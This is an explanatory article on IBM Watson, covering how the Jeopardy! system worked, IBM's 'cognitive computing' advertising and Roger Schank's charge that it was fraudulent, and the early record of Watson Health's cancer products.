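# IBM Watson Health's "cognitive computing" marketing and its critics

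## What Watson was and what IBM meant by "cognitive computing"

Watson is a question-answering program that the American technology company IBM built to play the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. After the program won in 2011, IBM sold a wide range of business software under the same name. It marketed this software as "cognitive", describing systems that understand language, reason about evidence and learn from experience, and promised that they would change medicine in particular. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) replied that the software did not understand, reason or learn. Much of the dispute is about what those three verbs mean.

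### The *Jeopardy!* program

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to buzz in and respond to clues on almost any subject. A right response earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so players have to find an answer and decide whether it is worth the risk. Computers were bad at this. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM's best earlier question-answering system, which a four-person team had developed for six years, got 13 percent of a sample of 500 clues right.

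On January 14, 2011, at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown, New York, Watson beat two of the best *Jeopardy!* players, Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row. David Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that the broadcast a month later "made headlines around the world".

Ferrucci's team called its design DeepQA, with QA for question answering. "We turned it into a multiple choice question," Ferrucci told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus years later in Aventine's podcast episode *And the winner is…Watson!* The program wrote its own list of possible answers, scored each one against the evidence, and picked the best. It worked from a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and had no access to the web during play.

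In a $600 clue about cell division, mitosis splits the nucleus and cytokinesis "splits this liquid cushioning the nucleus". The answer is cytoplasm.

The program starts by parsing the clue's grammar, looking for names and relations, and picking out the word that gives the kind of answer wanted, here "liquid". Ferrucci and colleagues call this word the lexical answer type, and specify that the program finds it "without any attempt to understand its semantics". They counted 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues, so they did not try to build a special database for each.

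The program then searched its library for possible answers, such as article titles, names and phrases from passages. For the cell clue, *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a set of slides with the same title as the article, lists organelle, vacuole, cytoplasm, plasma, mitochondria and blood. A typical clue yielded several hundred candidates, most of them useless. This step only had to include the right answer somewhere among them, because no later step could add it. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was in the top 250. A quick filter then cut the list to roughly 100.

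For each surviving candidate, the program searches again with the candidate added to the query, then runs more than 50 separate scoring routines on the results. One routine measures whether the candidate is the right kind of thing, in this case a liquid. On Ferrucci's slide, plasma scores 0.7 and cytoplasm only 0.2, so the program would get the clue wrong on this test alone. But it has also found a passage describing cytoplasm as a fluid that surrounds the nucleus. To count this passage as evidence that cytoplasm is a liquid, the program needs a link between "fluid" and "liquid". The slide shows a question mark for WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by hand, but a "yes" for a link that the software extracted from patterns in a large body of text, so the passage supports cytoplasm.

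Each score then needs a weight, which sets how much a match of type, for example, counts relative to an overlap of words. IBM's engineers ran the program over old clues with known answers and used machine learning to find the weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the simplest version of such a model, the program multiplies each score by its weight and turns the sum into a probability. Watson stacked several models and used different ones for different classes of clue. The whole procedure for answering a clue took two hours on a single processor, but two to six seconds when spread over 2,880 processor cores.

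The program produced a ranked list of answers, each with a confidence score, and buzzed only if the top score was high enough. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the value of accurate scores with an imaginary system that knows the answer to 40 percent of all clues. If its scores are worthless, it will be right 40 percent of the time however selective it is, but if they are perfect, it can choose to answer only the half of the clues it is surest of and get 80 percent of those right. By 2010 the actual program could attempt 70 percent of clues and get about 85 percent of those right. During his winning streak, Jennings had answered 62 percent of clues and got 92 percent of those right, but he had to compete with rivals on the buzzer, which the program did not have to do in its test.

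The program's most famous mistake came in a Final Jeopardy round, where every player must respond. In the category U.S. Cities, the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by a row of question marks. A person would rule out Toronto from the category alone, but DeepQA treated a category match as one piece of evidence that other evidence could outweigh. The question marks indicated low confidence. Ferrucci says in the Aventine episode that Watson would never have buzzed on an ordinary clue with that answer, and that Chicago was its second choice. Marcus also attributes Watson's cautious bet of $947 to the confidence figure, but that seems to be a mistake, since players in this round bet after seeing the category and before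 seeing the clue.

Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose earlier work fed into Watson, told Hardesty (2011), for *The Brains Behind Watson*, that nearly every technique in it had existed for years, and that IBM had carried them out "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did". He thought the most important part of the design was how it weighed thousands of candidate answers. He also took blunders like its "Toronto" answer as a sign that Watson had nothing like human cognition.

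### From program to brand

IBM had customers in mind from the start, and the 2010 article already names health care, compliance and customer support as uses. It also describes an early test of how well DeepQA worked on a different set of questions, taken from a standard research competition. DeepQA's accuracy was about 35 percent at first. The team spent a few weeks adding components made for that competition and retraining the weights, which raised accuracy above 60 percent. So the architecture carried over, but each new field needed its own texts, components and training questions.

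In 2014 IBM set up a Watson business unit, and in April 2015 a second one for medicine, Watson Health. IBM came to use the name for many separate products, most of which were not the *Jeopardy!* program, so a buyer could not tell from the name what a product contained. Some products resembled the original. *Your cognitive future*, a report from IBM's in-house research group, the IBM Institute for Business Value, describes a service at the insurer USAA that answered questions from people leaving the military. Staff spent more than six months training it, beginning with 2,000 questions. The report also describes systems less like the *Jeopardy!* program, including a toolkit at Baylor College of Medicine that went through 70,000 scientific articles to predict which proteins act on p53, a protein that matters in many cancers. *The Era of Cognitive Systems* (High, 2012), an IBM guide for business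 readers by Watson's chief technology officer, says that many Watson products combined Watson with ordinary statistics, business rules and reporting software.

### Why "cognitive"?

The term "cognitive computing" came from the top of IBM Research. In his preface to *Smart Machines*, the laboratory's director, John Kelly, says he asked a handful of IBM scientists to look decades ahead and sketch how computing would change, and that their debate ended in a shared belief in an "era of cognitive computing". Kelly was presenting the idea in public by October 2011, at a colloquium that Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, described on his blog. Kelly divided computing into three eras. The first was that of tabulating machines, which counted, and the second that of programmable computers. The third would belong to systems that handle huge volumes of information, understand natural language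 and learn, with Watson as one of the most advanced examples so far. Ferrucci spoke next, and the title of his talk used the older term, artificial intelligence. He summarized AI modestly, as detecting meaning that originates with people.

IBM avoided the term "artificial intelligence" partly because of its connotations. The trade magazine KMWorld, in *AI*, recalls that AI "was deemed too strong a term at the time". Kelly's explanation, in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an essay for the Computing Research Association, is that Hollywood and the press had distorted the term. IBM also said its systems had a different aim. Its 2016 reply to a White House request for information, which the blog post *Cognitive Computing* quotes, prefers "augmented intelligence", meaning systems that extend human expertise, over systems that try to replicate human intelligence. Speakers at an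 IBM event that VDC Research, a market research firm, attended said that an AI would tell a doctor what to do, while a cognitive system gives the doctor information and leaves the decision to the doctor. IBM did not keep to this distinction consistently, and its own blog post about the White House reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, speaks of "AI, or 'cognitive,' systems" as if the two were the same.

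People at IBM did not all mean the same thing by "cognitive". *Cognitive Systems* (Kreulen, 2014), an IBM Research report, opens with four different descriptions from inside the company. One, from a project on brain-inspired chips, describes approximating the "mind-like function" of the human brain with little power and in a small space. That has almost nothing to do with DeepQA, which ran on conventional servers.

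IBM's senior management put forward the definition in Kelly's essay, which says that cognitive systems "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact with humans". Kelly writes that older systems were deterministic and cognitive ones are probabilistic. A payroll program, for example, applies fixed rules and returns one figure, without estimating how likely it is to be right. DeepQA returns several candidate answers, such as cytoplasm and plasma, with an estimate for each, so this part of the contrast is accurate. The essay also says that people do not explicitly program cognitive systems. This fits DeepQA less well because, according to Ferrucci's slides, the part that processes the question has 6,000 rules.

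Kelly wrote in the essay that "none of this involves either sentience or autonomy", and that success would lie in practical results and would not require a machine that passes as human. IBM's ethics principles of January 2017, which chief executive Ginni Rometty presented at the World Economic Forum, likewise state that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". But Kelly still had very large ambitions for the technology, calling it "our best—perhaps our only—chance" to help tackle problems such as cancer, climate change and the complexity of the world economy.

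Kelly's texts also differ in tense. In *Smart Machines*, a book whose copyright IBM holds, Kelly and Hamm (2013) call the computers of their day "brilliant idiots" and put nearly all their claims about cognitive systems in the future tense: the systems *will* draw inferences, *will* have "some form of understanding", and will "in a sense, program themselves". In a later essay, Kelly uses the present tense and says that since *Jeopardy!* Watson has developed "understanding, reasoning, and learning that go far beyond deciphering information".

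### Understand, reason, learn

Each of these verbs has a weak sense, which computer scientists use among themselves, and a strong sense, which everyone else uses. IBM uses both in its writing, sometimes on the same page.

In a weak sense, a program understands a sentence if it extracts enough structure to process it correctly. DeepQA does this in its first step, the analysis of the clue, and Ferrucci and colleagues write carefully that the system "attempts to understand" what the question is asking. High has a section headed "IBM Watson understands language", but concedes a few lines later that Watson "does not really understand the individual words". High explains that it works with features of language, from which it can estimate whether one passage supports another. In the everyday sense, understanding the cell clue means knowing what a cell is and what it means for a liquid to cushion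 something. Marcus says in the Aventine episode that the program knew none of this. Yet the IBM Institute for Business Value invites the everyday sense, and suggests consciousness as well, by printing a dictionary definition of "cognitive" in its executive summary: relating to "conscious mental activities (such as thinking, understanding, learning and remembering)". Kelly and Rometty had said the systems lacked consciousness.

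"Reason" corresponds to scoring evidence. High describes hundreds of "reasoning algorithms", each of which compares the question with a possible answer in one way and produces a score. One clue asked who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, and the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A routine that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Another clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and the program found a sentence saying that Ford had pardoned Nixon that day. Counting shared words cannot show which man was pardoned, but a routine that matches the grammar of the clue to that of the sentence identifies Nixon as the object of the pardoning. This can fairly be called inference, though of a narrow and piecemeal sort. In the strong sense, to reason is to follow an argument because one understands what it is about. An IBM-sponsored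 article in Defense One (2017) makes this stronger claim, saying that cognitive systems "reason by grasping underlying concepts". The IBM Institute for Business Value explains the word by saying that the systems show insights "very similar to those of humans".

In the weak sense of "learn", a program fits weights to questions whose answers people already know and extracts links such as the one between fluid and liquid. This is learning as the field of machine learning defines it, and Watson depended on it. It also made Watson dependent on the past clues it had learned from. Ferrucci told Marcus that when the team sorted its test clues by date, performance fell by about ten percent from the mid-1980s on because the show's writers had changed their style, and that the drop was enough to put Watson out of contention until the team dealt with it. The everyday sense of "learn" is closer to what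 a junior doctor does, picking things up from each case. Defense One's sponsored article says cognitive systems sharpen their expertise "with each new data point, interaction and outcome", and High says Watson gets smarter "with each iteration and interaction". Ferrucci's slides from 2010, however, describe the *Jeopardy!* training as a batch process and list continuous learning as something still to be built. Some years later, the IBM Institute for Business Value acknowledged that current cognitive systems were still "predominantly trained systems", which relied on human experts to teach them and took a good deal of labor.

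## The television commercials and Roger Schank's charge of fraud

In the fall of 2015, IBM took its claims about understanding, reasoning and learning to television. Its agency, Ogilvy & Mather, produced a series of 30-second commercials in which Watson talks with people. The most famous, with the songwriter Bob Dylan, first ran during *Monday Night Football* in early October. Six weeks later, Roger Schank, who had worked on getting computers to understand language since the 1960s, wrote on his blog that the commercials were fraudulent.

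### The campaign

Dylan sits on a couch with his guitar while a synthetic voice speaks to him from a laptop. According to the transcript in Aleteia's *With artificial intelligence the times they are a changin* (2015), the voice says it has read all of his lyrics to improve its language skills, can read 800 million pages per second, and has found that his major themes are that time passes and love fades. "That sounds about right," Dylan replies. The voice says it has never known love, and Dylan suggests they write a song together. He walks out when the voice begins to sing nonsense syllables. The closing line on the screen is "IBM Watson thinks with us to outthink the limits of creativity."

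Two companion spots ran at the same time. MediaPost's *Resistance Is Futile* describes one in which Ken Jennings and Watson, his old *Jeopardy!* opponent, catch up on the years since their match. Jennings has written books and gone on a speaking tour, and Watson has learned Japanese. In the other, a girl named Annabelle, about to turn seven, tells Watson that she can eat cake this year, unlike last year, when she was sick with cancer. Adweek, an advertising trade magazine, identified her as an actress playing a cancer survivor.

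IBM said that the analysis of Dylan's lyrics was real. Its spokeswoman Laurie Friedman told Walsh (2015), for *Tangled up in Big Blue*, that IBM's data scientists had applied Watson to 320 songs, using "personality analysis, tone analyzer, keyword extraction". At the advertised reading speed, Watson would have read the songs in about a millionth of a second, so the speed can have had little to do with the result. The advertising agency Ogilvy reported a different finding when it entered the campaign for a prize at the Cannes Lions festival (2016). It wrote that Watson had discovered that Dylan's persona grew more rebellious as he aged, "a surprise given his widely perceived rebellious youth". Both findings could have come from the same analysis, but only the first appeared in the commercial.

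Ann Rubin, IBM's vice president of branded content, told Adweek that this was "more than an advertising campaign" and called it a point of view that ran through all of IBM's marketing, its internal communications and its dealings with sellers and employees. Schank's *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (Education Outrage, 2015) quotes a longer passage from Adweek, in which Rubin says that the commercials would help people understand cognitive computing and that anyone who embraced it could "outthink cancer, outthink risk, outthink doubt, outthink competitors".

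IBM wanted Watson to seem like a person, or at least friendly. In remarks reprinted in 7wData's *IBM Shows Off Artificial Intelligence in New Watson Spots*, Rubin said of an earlier pair of spots that Watson "humanizes the cognitive technology a little bit" and that the voice was a key element. IBM and Ogilvy later wrote in a summary for the Effie advertising awards that one in three people thought AI could end the human race, so they had spent five years building a friendlier image of it. IBM also had a commercial reason, because its revenue was falling. Vanian (2015) reported in *Bob Dylan gets tangled up in Big Blue* that the company hoped Watson could help stop the decline.

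### What viewers heard about medicine

The Annabelle spot was one of several that showed Watson helping doctors. A month earlier, during the U.S. Open tennis tournament, IBM had run a Watson Health ad in which an app tracks the health of a runner named Ted through wearable devices. MedCity News' *IBM commercials highlight Watson Health* (2015) quotes the opening: "My name is Watson. I'm helping doctors keep people healthy." In another ad, Andrea Sikon of the Cleveland Clinic prepares for an appointment with Watson's help. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic physician featured in IBM Watson ad* reports that Watson tells her it has compared the patient's lab results with notes on earlier treatments and checked them against medical journals.

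In its caption for the Annabelle spot, reproduced by the blog 8Asians, IBM presents Watson as already working with doctors to find treatments, "to outthink cancer, one patient at a time". In the spot, Watson tells Annabelle only that it can help doctors identify treatments, and does not claim to have helped her doctors. But a viewer who sees a child who has recovered from cancer, and then hears that Watson helps doctors treat cancer, will probably connect the two.

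In February 2017 the tax preparer H&R Block, which had begun using Watson in its offices, advertised it during the Super Bowl with a commercial by a different agency, Fallon. In the commercial, the actor Jon Hamm introduces Watson as "one of the most powerful tools our species has created". Oster recounts in *Jon Hamm Introduces H&R Block's 'Future' in Super Bowl Spot from Fallon* that Hamm mentions that Watson helps doctors fight disease, predicts weather patterns and improves education, and then announces that H&R Block will "unleash it on your taxes". H&R Block could treat Watson's medical work as common knowledge and use it as a credential for a tax product. Schank did not discuss the evidence from hospitals, which is needed to judge that credential.

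### Schank and the word "cognitive"

Schank taught at Stanford, Yale and Northwestern, and helped found the journal *Cognitive Science* and the Cognitive Science Society. He made his name with conceptual dependency theory, which represents a sentence's meaning with symbols for people, objects, events and causes, so that sentences with the same meaning have the same representation even if their words differ. He later added "scripts", larger blocks of knowledge about how familiar situations go. A program with a restaurant script could infer that a man who ordered a steak and left a tip had probably eaten the steak. He then moved to case-based reasoning, in which a computer compares a new situation with old ones and updates its stored knowledge as a result.

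Schank also knew how hard it was to turn such ideas into products. *Where's the AI?* (Schank, 1991) describes FRUMP, a program his group built in 1978 to extract the gist of news stories. It covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly 75 percent of the stories about them. A defense agency wanted to use it, but a year of paying people to type in more knowledge improved it only slightly. His company then built a much narrower program that read messages about money transfers between banks. That program worked, but it took about thirty person-years to build, much of it spent on details such as the abbreviations of bank names.

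Schank had started a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981 and published a book called *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984. When IBM announced an era of cognitive systems three decades later, it was using his words for the kind of technology he had spent his career arguing against. He complained in the post that IBM clearly had not read his work, "although they seem to like the words I used". Schank was an expert on the subject, but he also had a stake in what "cognitive" meant. That stake helps explain the post's heated tone and the high standard he applied, but his argument has to be judged on its merits.

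### The argument of November 2015

Schank argues that reasoning requires goals, plans, ways of attaining them, a grasp of what other people may believe, and past experiences to reason from. He adds that a point of view helps. He asks what Watson's view is on ISIS, the jihadist group then in the news, and says any thinking entity would have one. He concedes that dogs do not, but says a dog at least knows how to get his attention. Watson, he argues, has none of this and only counts words. Since IBM tells the public that Watson reasons, he concludes that IBM is "simply lying" and that the ads are fraudulent. He grants that crunching words may be of value to some people.

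Most of the post defends the claim about counting words, with Dylan as the main example. Schank writes that anyone who lived through the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer, and nobody would say his main theme was that love fades. "The Times They Are a-Changin'" is a well-known protest song, but its lyrics don't mention civil rights or Vietnam. Listeners make those connections from what they know about the period. A program that has only the words cannot find the subject, however many pages it reads per second. Schank adds that he had recently asked a man in his twenties about Dylan, and the man had never heard of him and knew little about the 1960s, which Schank says is also true of Watson.

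Schank's argument works better as a point about background knowledge than as a refutation of the commercial. IBM ran its tools on 320 songs from a career of more than fifty years, and only a small share of them are protest songs. One passage Schank quotes describes Dylan's moves from protest to country, to pop and back to folk. "Time passes and love fades" is a banal summary of that catalog and could fit many other songwriters' work, but it is not obviously wrong. The song's history also supports Schank in a way he does not mention. Dylan recorded it in 1963, before American combat troops went to Vietnam, so its connection with that war came from later listeners and could not have been in the words.

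Schank's second example needs no knowledge of music. Someone says that a friend has been buying a lot of sleeping pills and that they are worried. A listener would realize at once that the friend may be considering suicide, and might suggest going over to talk. To do so, the listener has to supply several things the speaker did not say: that large amounts of sleeping pills can kill, that people sometimes use them for suicide, that the speaker is worried about this and not the cost, and that a worried friend wants help. Schank says that Watson would do none of this.

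Schank's example is a little easier for a word-counting program than he supposes. "Sleeping pills" and "suicide" often appear near each other in text, so a program could flag the topic from that association alone. But it would probably also flag a friend who was buying sleeping pills to stock a pharmacy. To tell the two cases apart, it would need some representation of why people buy things, which is what Schank's scripts were for.

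### The teacher commercial

IBM released another commercial in the same format, and Schank responded on January 17, 2016 with *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI*, published in Education Outrage. In the commercial, Watson greets Ashley Bryant, a teacher of small children, and says it has read that she has the hardest job in the world. It offers her advice drawn from other educators' accumulated knowledge and says it can tailor a curriculum for each student by cross-referencing aptitude, development and geography. When Bryant interrupts to ask how to keep the children quiet, Watson answers that there is no known solution.

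"Every single line of this is nonsense," Schank writes, and he goes through the lines in order. He asks how Watson knows who Bryant is, and why it chooses the remark about the hardest job over everything else it has read containing the word "teacher", such as "teaching is something teachers do". To choose well, he argues, it would need a model of small talk with strangers and some idea that the remark might sound condescending. When Bryant says that the difficulty of the job is why she has come, Watson starts listing its abilities, whereas a good teacher would ask what her problem was. Schank thinks that Watson could probably give more math problems to a student who had got some wrong, but that a real curriculum designer works out what students find hard and what they want to learn, which has little to do with geography. Finally, he asks why Watson does not look up "quiet" in its accumulated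 knowledge. His answer is that IBM wrote the exchange to sell a product and that, like most advertising, it rests on "minimal truth".

Schank weakens his case by treating all the lines alike. The greeting, the small talk and the closing joke are dramatization. Viewers would take them as evidence of what Watson can do only if they thought the conversation was a recording of a real one, though some might well have thought so in 2015, when people were already talking to Siri on their phones. But "I can tailor a curriculum for each student" is a claim about what a school would get for its money. Schank's objection to that line is the strongest in the post, because he explains specifically what tailoring a curriculum involves and which small part of it he thinks the software could do.

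### Did Watson only count words?

"Counting words" is a wrong description of the *Jeopardy!* program, since DeepQA also compared dates and grammatical structure. Schank was careless about how it worked. In an essay from the same year, *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (Schank, 2015), he writes that "Watson depends on Google", although the program had no connection to the web during the game. The essay also discusses a clue that asked for the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "What is a leg?", but the right answer was that Eyser was missing one. Schank's diagnosis, that the program knew the names of body parts but not what makes something an oddity, is plausible.

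However, IBM did not claim to have used DeepQA on Dylan's lyrics. It named three separate tools, and 2015 descriptions of two of them are much closer to Schank's picture. Michigan Public's *I Asked A Computer To Be My Life Coach* (2015) explains that, for personality analysis, IBM's researchers took dictionaries in which psychologists had linked words to traits, and applied them to posts on Twitter, Facebook and blogs, along with machine learning. The Tone Analyzer sorted language into emotional, social and writing tones, and reported how many words fell into each subcategory. In a trial described in Smithsonian magazine's *IBM's Tone Analyzer Could Save You From Sending That Awkward Email*, an early version marked the "missing" in "I'm missing you" as negative. It also missed "stupidity" and "idiot" in a furious email from a stranger, and scored the email high for agreeableness. Rama Akkiraju,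 who led the team, said that later versions would almost certainly handle context better.

So Schank was wrong about Watson's most famous system but roughly right about the tools behind the commercial that made him angry. This may explain the odd finding in Ogilvy's prize entry, since a program that judges rebelliousness mainly by vocabulary could easily miss it in the early protest songs, which make their point through images of water and weather.

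Schank's definition of reasoning is more open to doubt. Kelly used the phrase "reason with purpose" for cognitive systems, including a program that weighs evidence and attaches a probability to each answer. Many computer scientists would have called this reasoning, and few would have required the program to have an opinion on ISIS. No existing system met Schank's standard, as he knew. In 1991 he had written that if AI means a machine that learns, "no one has actually done any AI at all". He also applied the standard to his own work, and said of his program for finding the right story to tell a user that "it doesn't know what it is saying". He objected that IBM did not admit as much about Watson.

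That complaint has force because IBM's advertising used Schank's sense of the words more than Kelly's. The sentence Schank attacks most, that cognitive systems "understand, reason and learn", is Adweek's summary of the campaign, not a quotation from Rubin. But Ogilvy made the same claim in its prize entry, writing that cognitive systems have "human" characteristics and can therefore understand, reason and learn. IBM's website, which Ultimate Classic Rock quoted in its story on the Dylan spot, described Watson as "built to mirror the same learning process that we have". In a 2016 spot with the actor Ken Watanabe, listed on iSpot.tv as *IBM Watson TV Spot, 'Ken Watanabe + IBM Watson On Communication'*, Watson claims to understand nuance, context and idiom in seven languages. IBM did hedge at times. Its campaign copy, as reprinted by Open Culture, promised only that digital things could, "in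 a sense", "think", but the commercials left out that qualification.

### False, misleading or fraudulent

Schank uses "fraudulent", "lying" and "nonsense" more or less interchangeably, but they are different charges. A statement can be misleading without being false, if it leads a reasonable audience to a false belief. To commit fraud under American law, roughly, someone must knowingly or recklessly make a false statement about something that matters, intend others to act on it, and cause a loss to people who rely on it. Puffery, which is boasting too vague for a sensible buyer to rely on, is legal.

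"Outthink cancer" is probably puffery. "Understand, reason and learn" is true only in the weak sense of each verb. Most viewers would have taken the strong sense, since the commercials showed a machine making conversation, recalling an old rival and regretting that it had never known love, so it is fair to call the phrase misleading. The Annabelle spot is also misleading in what it lets viewers infer about her recovery. The curriculum claim may have been simply false, but showing this would require knowing what IBM was selling to schools in January 2016, and Schank does not say.

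Schank does not establish fraud. He offers no evidence of what anyone at IBM believed and names no customer who lost money because of a commercial. When he writes that IBM "should know better", he accuses the company of carelessness more than deceit. The best evidence of intent comes from the advertisers, who said openly that they wanted to humanize the technology and change how people felt about AI. But people who want to make a product likable can sincerely believe that it does what they claim, and by Rubin's account IBM was telling its own employees the same story.

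Schank was more favorable to a later ad, which promised that Watson's data analysis tool would help people make smarter decisions. In a piece that Top Trends reposted in *Addressing the AI Hype*, he writes that Watson can probably do this, because people with more information can decide better, although Watson could not make the decision for them. Whether Watson can do what an ad promises is a reasonable test for the other commercials too, and the ones with Dylan and the teacher do worse on it.

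### The winter that did not come

Schank's November 2015 post ends with the forecast that "AI winter is coming soon." An AI winter is a period when funding and interest decline after the field fails to deliver what people promised. Schank had been right about this once before. In 1982, when investors were excited about expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), he ran a conference panel on the winter that "ridiculous expectations" were likely to bring. By his account, it began in 1984 and ended serious funding for his kind of research.

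The second forecast, of an AI winter, has not come true in the eleven years since, and investment in AI is many times what it was in 2015. There has been disappointment, some of it with Watson, and IBM now uses that disappointment in its advertising. When IBM (2025) launched its campaign "Let's create smarter business", Ogilvy's Liz Taylor said that they were "speaking into the disillusionment that's crept into the AI conversation". Investment has continued despite this disillusionment because the technology improved.

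The improvement came from the side of the field Schank had dismissed. After Schank died in January 2023, Lohr wrote in an obituary, *In memoriam*, that progress had come from statistical pattern-matching and not from teaching computers to reason as people do. Lohr added that ChatGPT, then two months old, had "no semblance of common sense or real-world understanding". Many people shared that view at the time, but it no longer describes how such programs perform on problems like Schank's.

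Language models of 2025 and 2026 handle Schank's examples easily. Told about the friend and the sleeping pills, they raise the possibility of suicide and suggest how to talk to the friend, and they can distinguish this case from the pharmacist's. They also connect "The Times They Are a-Changin'" with the civil rights movement, but this is weaker evidence, since so much has been written about the song that a model doesn't need to infer anything from the lyrics. The economist Gary Smith repeated Schank's charge in Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a "fraud"* (2019) and described a test with questions such as what "it" refers to in "I can't chop down that tree with this axe because it is too small". He reported that computers got about half of such questions right, no better than guessing. Language models have since passed 90 percent, the mark that the test's organizers had set.

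Schank's later piece also proposed ten questions that any person could answer easily but no computer could answer well. In one, you invite a friend to dinner and he tells you that he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, and will he use a knife and fork? Current models have no trouble with this. Another question is whom you love more, your parents, your spouse or your dog. A model can explain why someone might ask this, but it has no parents, spouse or dog, so the question tests for lived experience rather than an understanding of English.

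These abilities count against Schank's more general view that a program cannot draw real conclusions from statistics about words, but they don't make the commercials accurate, because the Watson of 2015 lacked them. Current models can also plan toward a goal that a user gives them and track what different characters in a story believe, which covers a good part of Schank's list of what reasoning requires. Schank might have replied that the goals still come from the user. His former student Kristian Hammond was more hopeful about Schank's legacy and told Lohr that language models were the "partner technology" that Schank's ideas had lacked.

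## The health care "moonshot" and what the cancer product did

By the time H&R Block used Watson's medical work to sell tax preparation, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, had been promising for almost two years that Watson would change health care. Cancer was her main example. The product she described most often was Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained to recommend treatments for individual patients.

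### Rometty's promises

In April 2015, a week after IBM launched Watson Health, Rometty appeared on Charlie Rose's PBS talk show. She recalled IBM's part in landing a man on the moon and said that "our moonshot will be the impact we will have on healthcare". She said this impact had "already started", but promised only that IBM would "do our part". *IBM CEO* (2015), a trade article on the interview, also quotes her account of how Watson worked. She said that it learned and that "you don't program it". According to her, it looked at a patient's records and suggested probable diagnoses, each with a confidence figure and a rationale, after being "fed and taught by all the best doctors in the world".

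Two months later, Robert Wachter, a specialist in hospital medicine, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that IBM was making some headway with Watson, but that he didn't think anyone would call Watson a technology that was changing the world (*IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*).

At the World Health Care Congress in 2016, Rometty called health care "one of our moonshots". According to Healthcare Innovation's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2016), she said Watson for Oncology analyzed medical records, identified treatment plans and ranked them with supporting evidence. It drew on 14,000 hours of curated data from Sloan Kettering and 300 medical publications, and the work was now spreading to other hospitals, including MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston.

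Her boldest claim came in February 2017, before more than 7,000 people at HIMSS, the main American conference on health information technology. "Cognitive healthcare is mainstream, it's real and it's here," she said, according to MedCity News (2017), adding that "moonshots are made to be landed". But she hedged more in this speech than before. Healthcare Innovation's *Cognitive Computing Has Put Us on the Verge of a "Golden Age"* (2017) quotes her as saying she would "never be arrogant enough to believe we could change healthcare itself", only "some small piece of it", though a little later she spoke of "large pieces". She said that the technology would assist doctors, not replace them, and that IBM would tell customers who had trained a system and on what data.

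With these hedges, IBM limited how much of health care it promised to change and left the decisions with doctors. But it did not hedge its claim that the technology was already mainstream, which was wrong for the cancer product. That September, the medical news site STAT investigated the product in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT found that just over 50 hospitals worldwide had agreements to use Watson for Oncology and only two American hospitals had adopted it.

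Sullivan's *Cognitive era is 'a profoundly hopeful moment in time'* (2017) notes that Rometty did not mention MD Anderson at HIMSS. The day before, Forbes had reported that the hospital had put its Watson project on hold. The project was separate from Watson for Oncology. It was meant to analyze the records of lung cancer and leukemia patients, advise on their care and match them with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that university auditors found MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on the project and skirted purchasing rules. About $39 million went to IBM and $23 million to the consulting firm PwC, according to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, and as of September 2016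 no doctor was using the system with patients. The audit was about purchasing, so it does not establish how far the technology was to blame. Chin, who had led the project, told STAT that the software struggled with the abbreviations, errors and shorthand in medical records, and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which treatments suited which patients.

### Cancer on *60 Minutes*

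In October 2016 Kelly showed Charlie Rose around Watson's hardware for the CBS program *60 Minutes*. He said that Watson starts out as "essentially a child" but that "as it's given data and given outcomes, it learns". Five years after a game show, he said, "we're in cancer now". He also said Watson was at "a few percent of its potential" and called the work a "multi-decade journey", according to the CBS News transcript, *Artificial intelligence positioned to be a game-changer*.

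The evidence came from Ned Sharpless, who ran the cancer center at the University of North Carolina. Every week, a group of his doctors reviewed the tumor mutations of patients for whom standard treatment had failed and looked for a drug or clinical trial that might suit them. Sharpless's team ran 1,000 past cases through Watson. In 99 percent of them, it found what the doctors had found. In 30 percent, compared with the roughly 5 percent Sharpless had expected, it also found something they had missed, often because a trial had just opened or a paper had just come out.

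This was probably the best evidence IBM had that Watson could help cancer doctors, but it came from a different product. IBM's blog post that night, *Revolutionizing Cancer Care*, identifies the software as Watson for Genomics, but the broadcast called it simply Watson, so a viewer could easily have credited the result to the product that recommended treatments. The test measured whether Watson found options and did not follow patients to see whether those options helped. One patient in the segment, Pam Sharpe, died of an infection before she could try the treatment that Watson's finding had suggested. When CBS repeated the segment in June 2017, IBM (2017) wrote that Watson had identified 300 therapies that a team of physicians "could not". Sharpless had said only that his doctors *had not* found the option for about 300 patients.

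### How Watson for Oncology arrived at its advice

STAT's reporters watched a training session for bladder cancer, in which three Sloan Kettering oncologists met with five IBM engineers and decided what Watson should recommend for each type of patient. Watson would show its first choices in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. The doctors got stuck on patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the group then considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation. "There's a lack of evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, but the group still had to decide which color to give the treatment.

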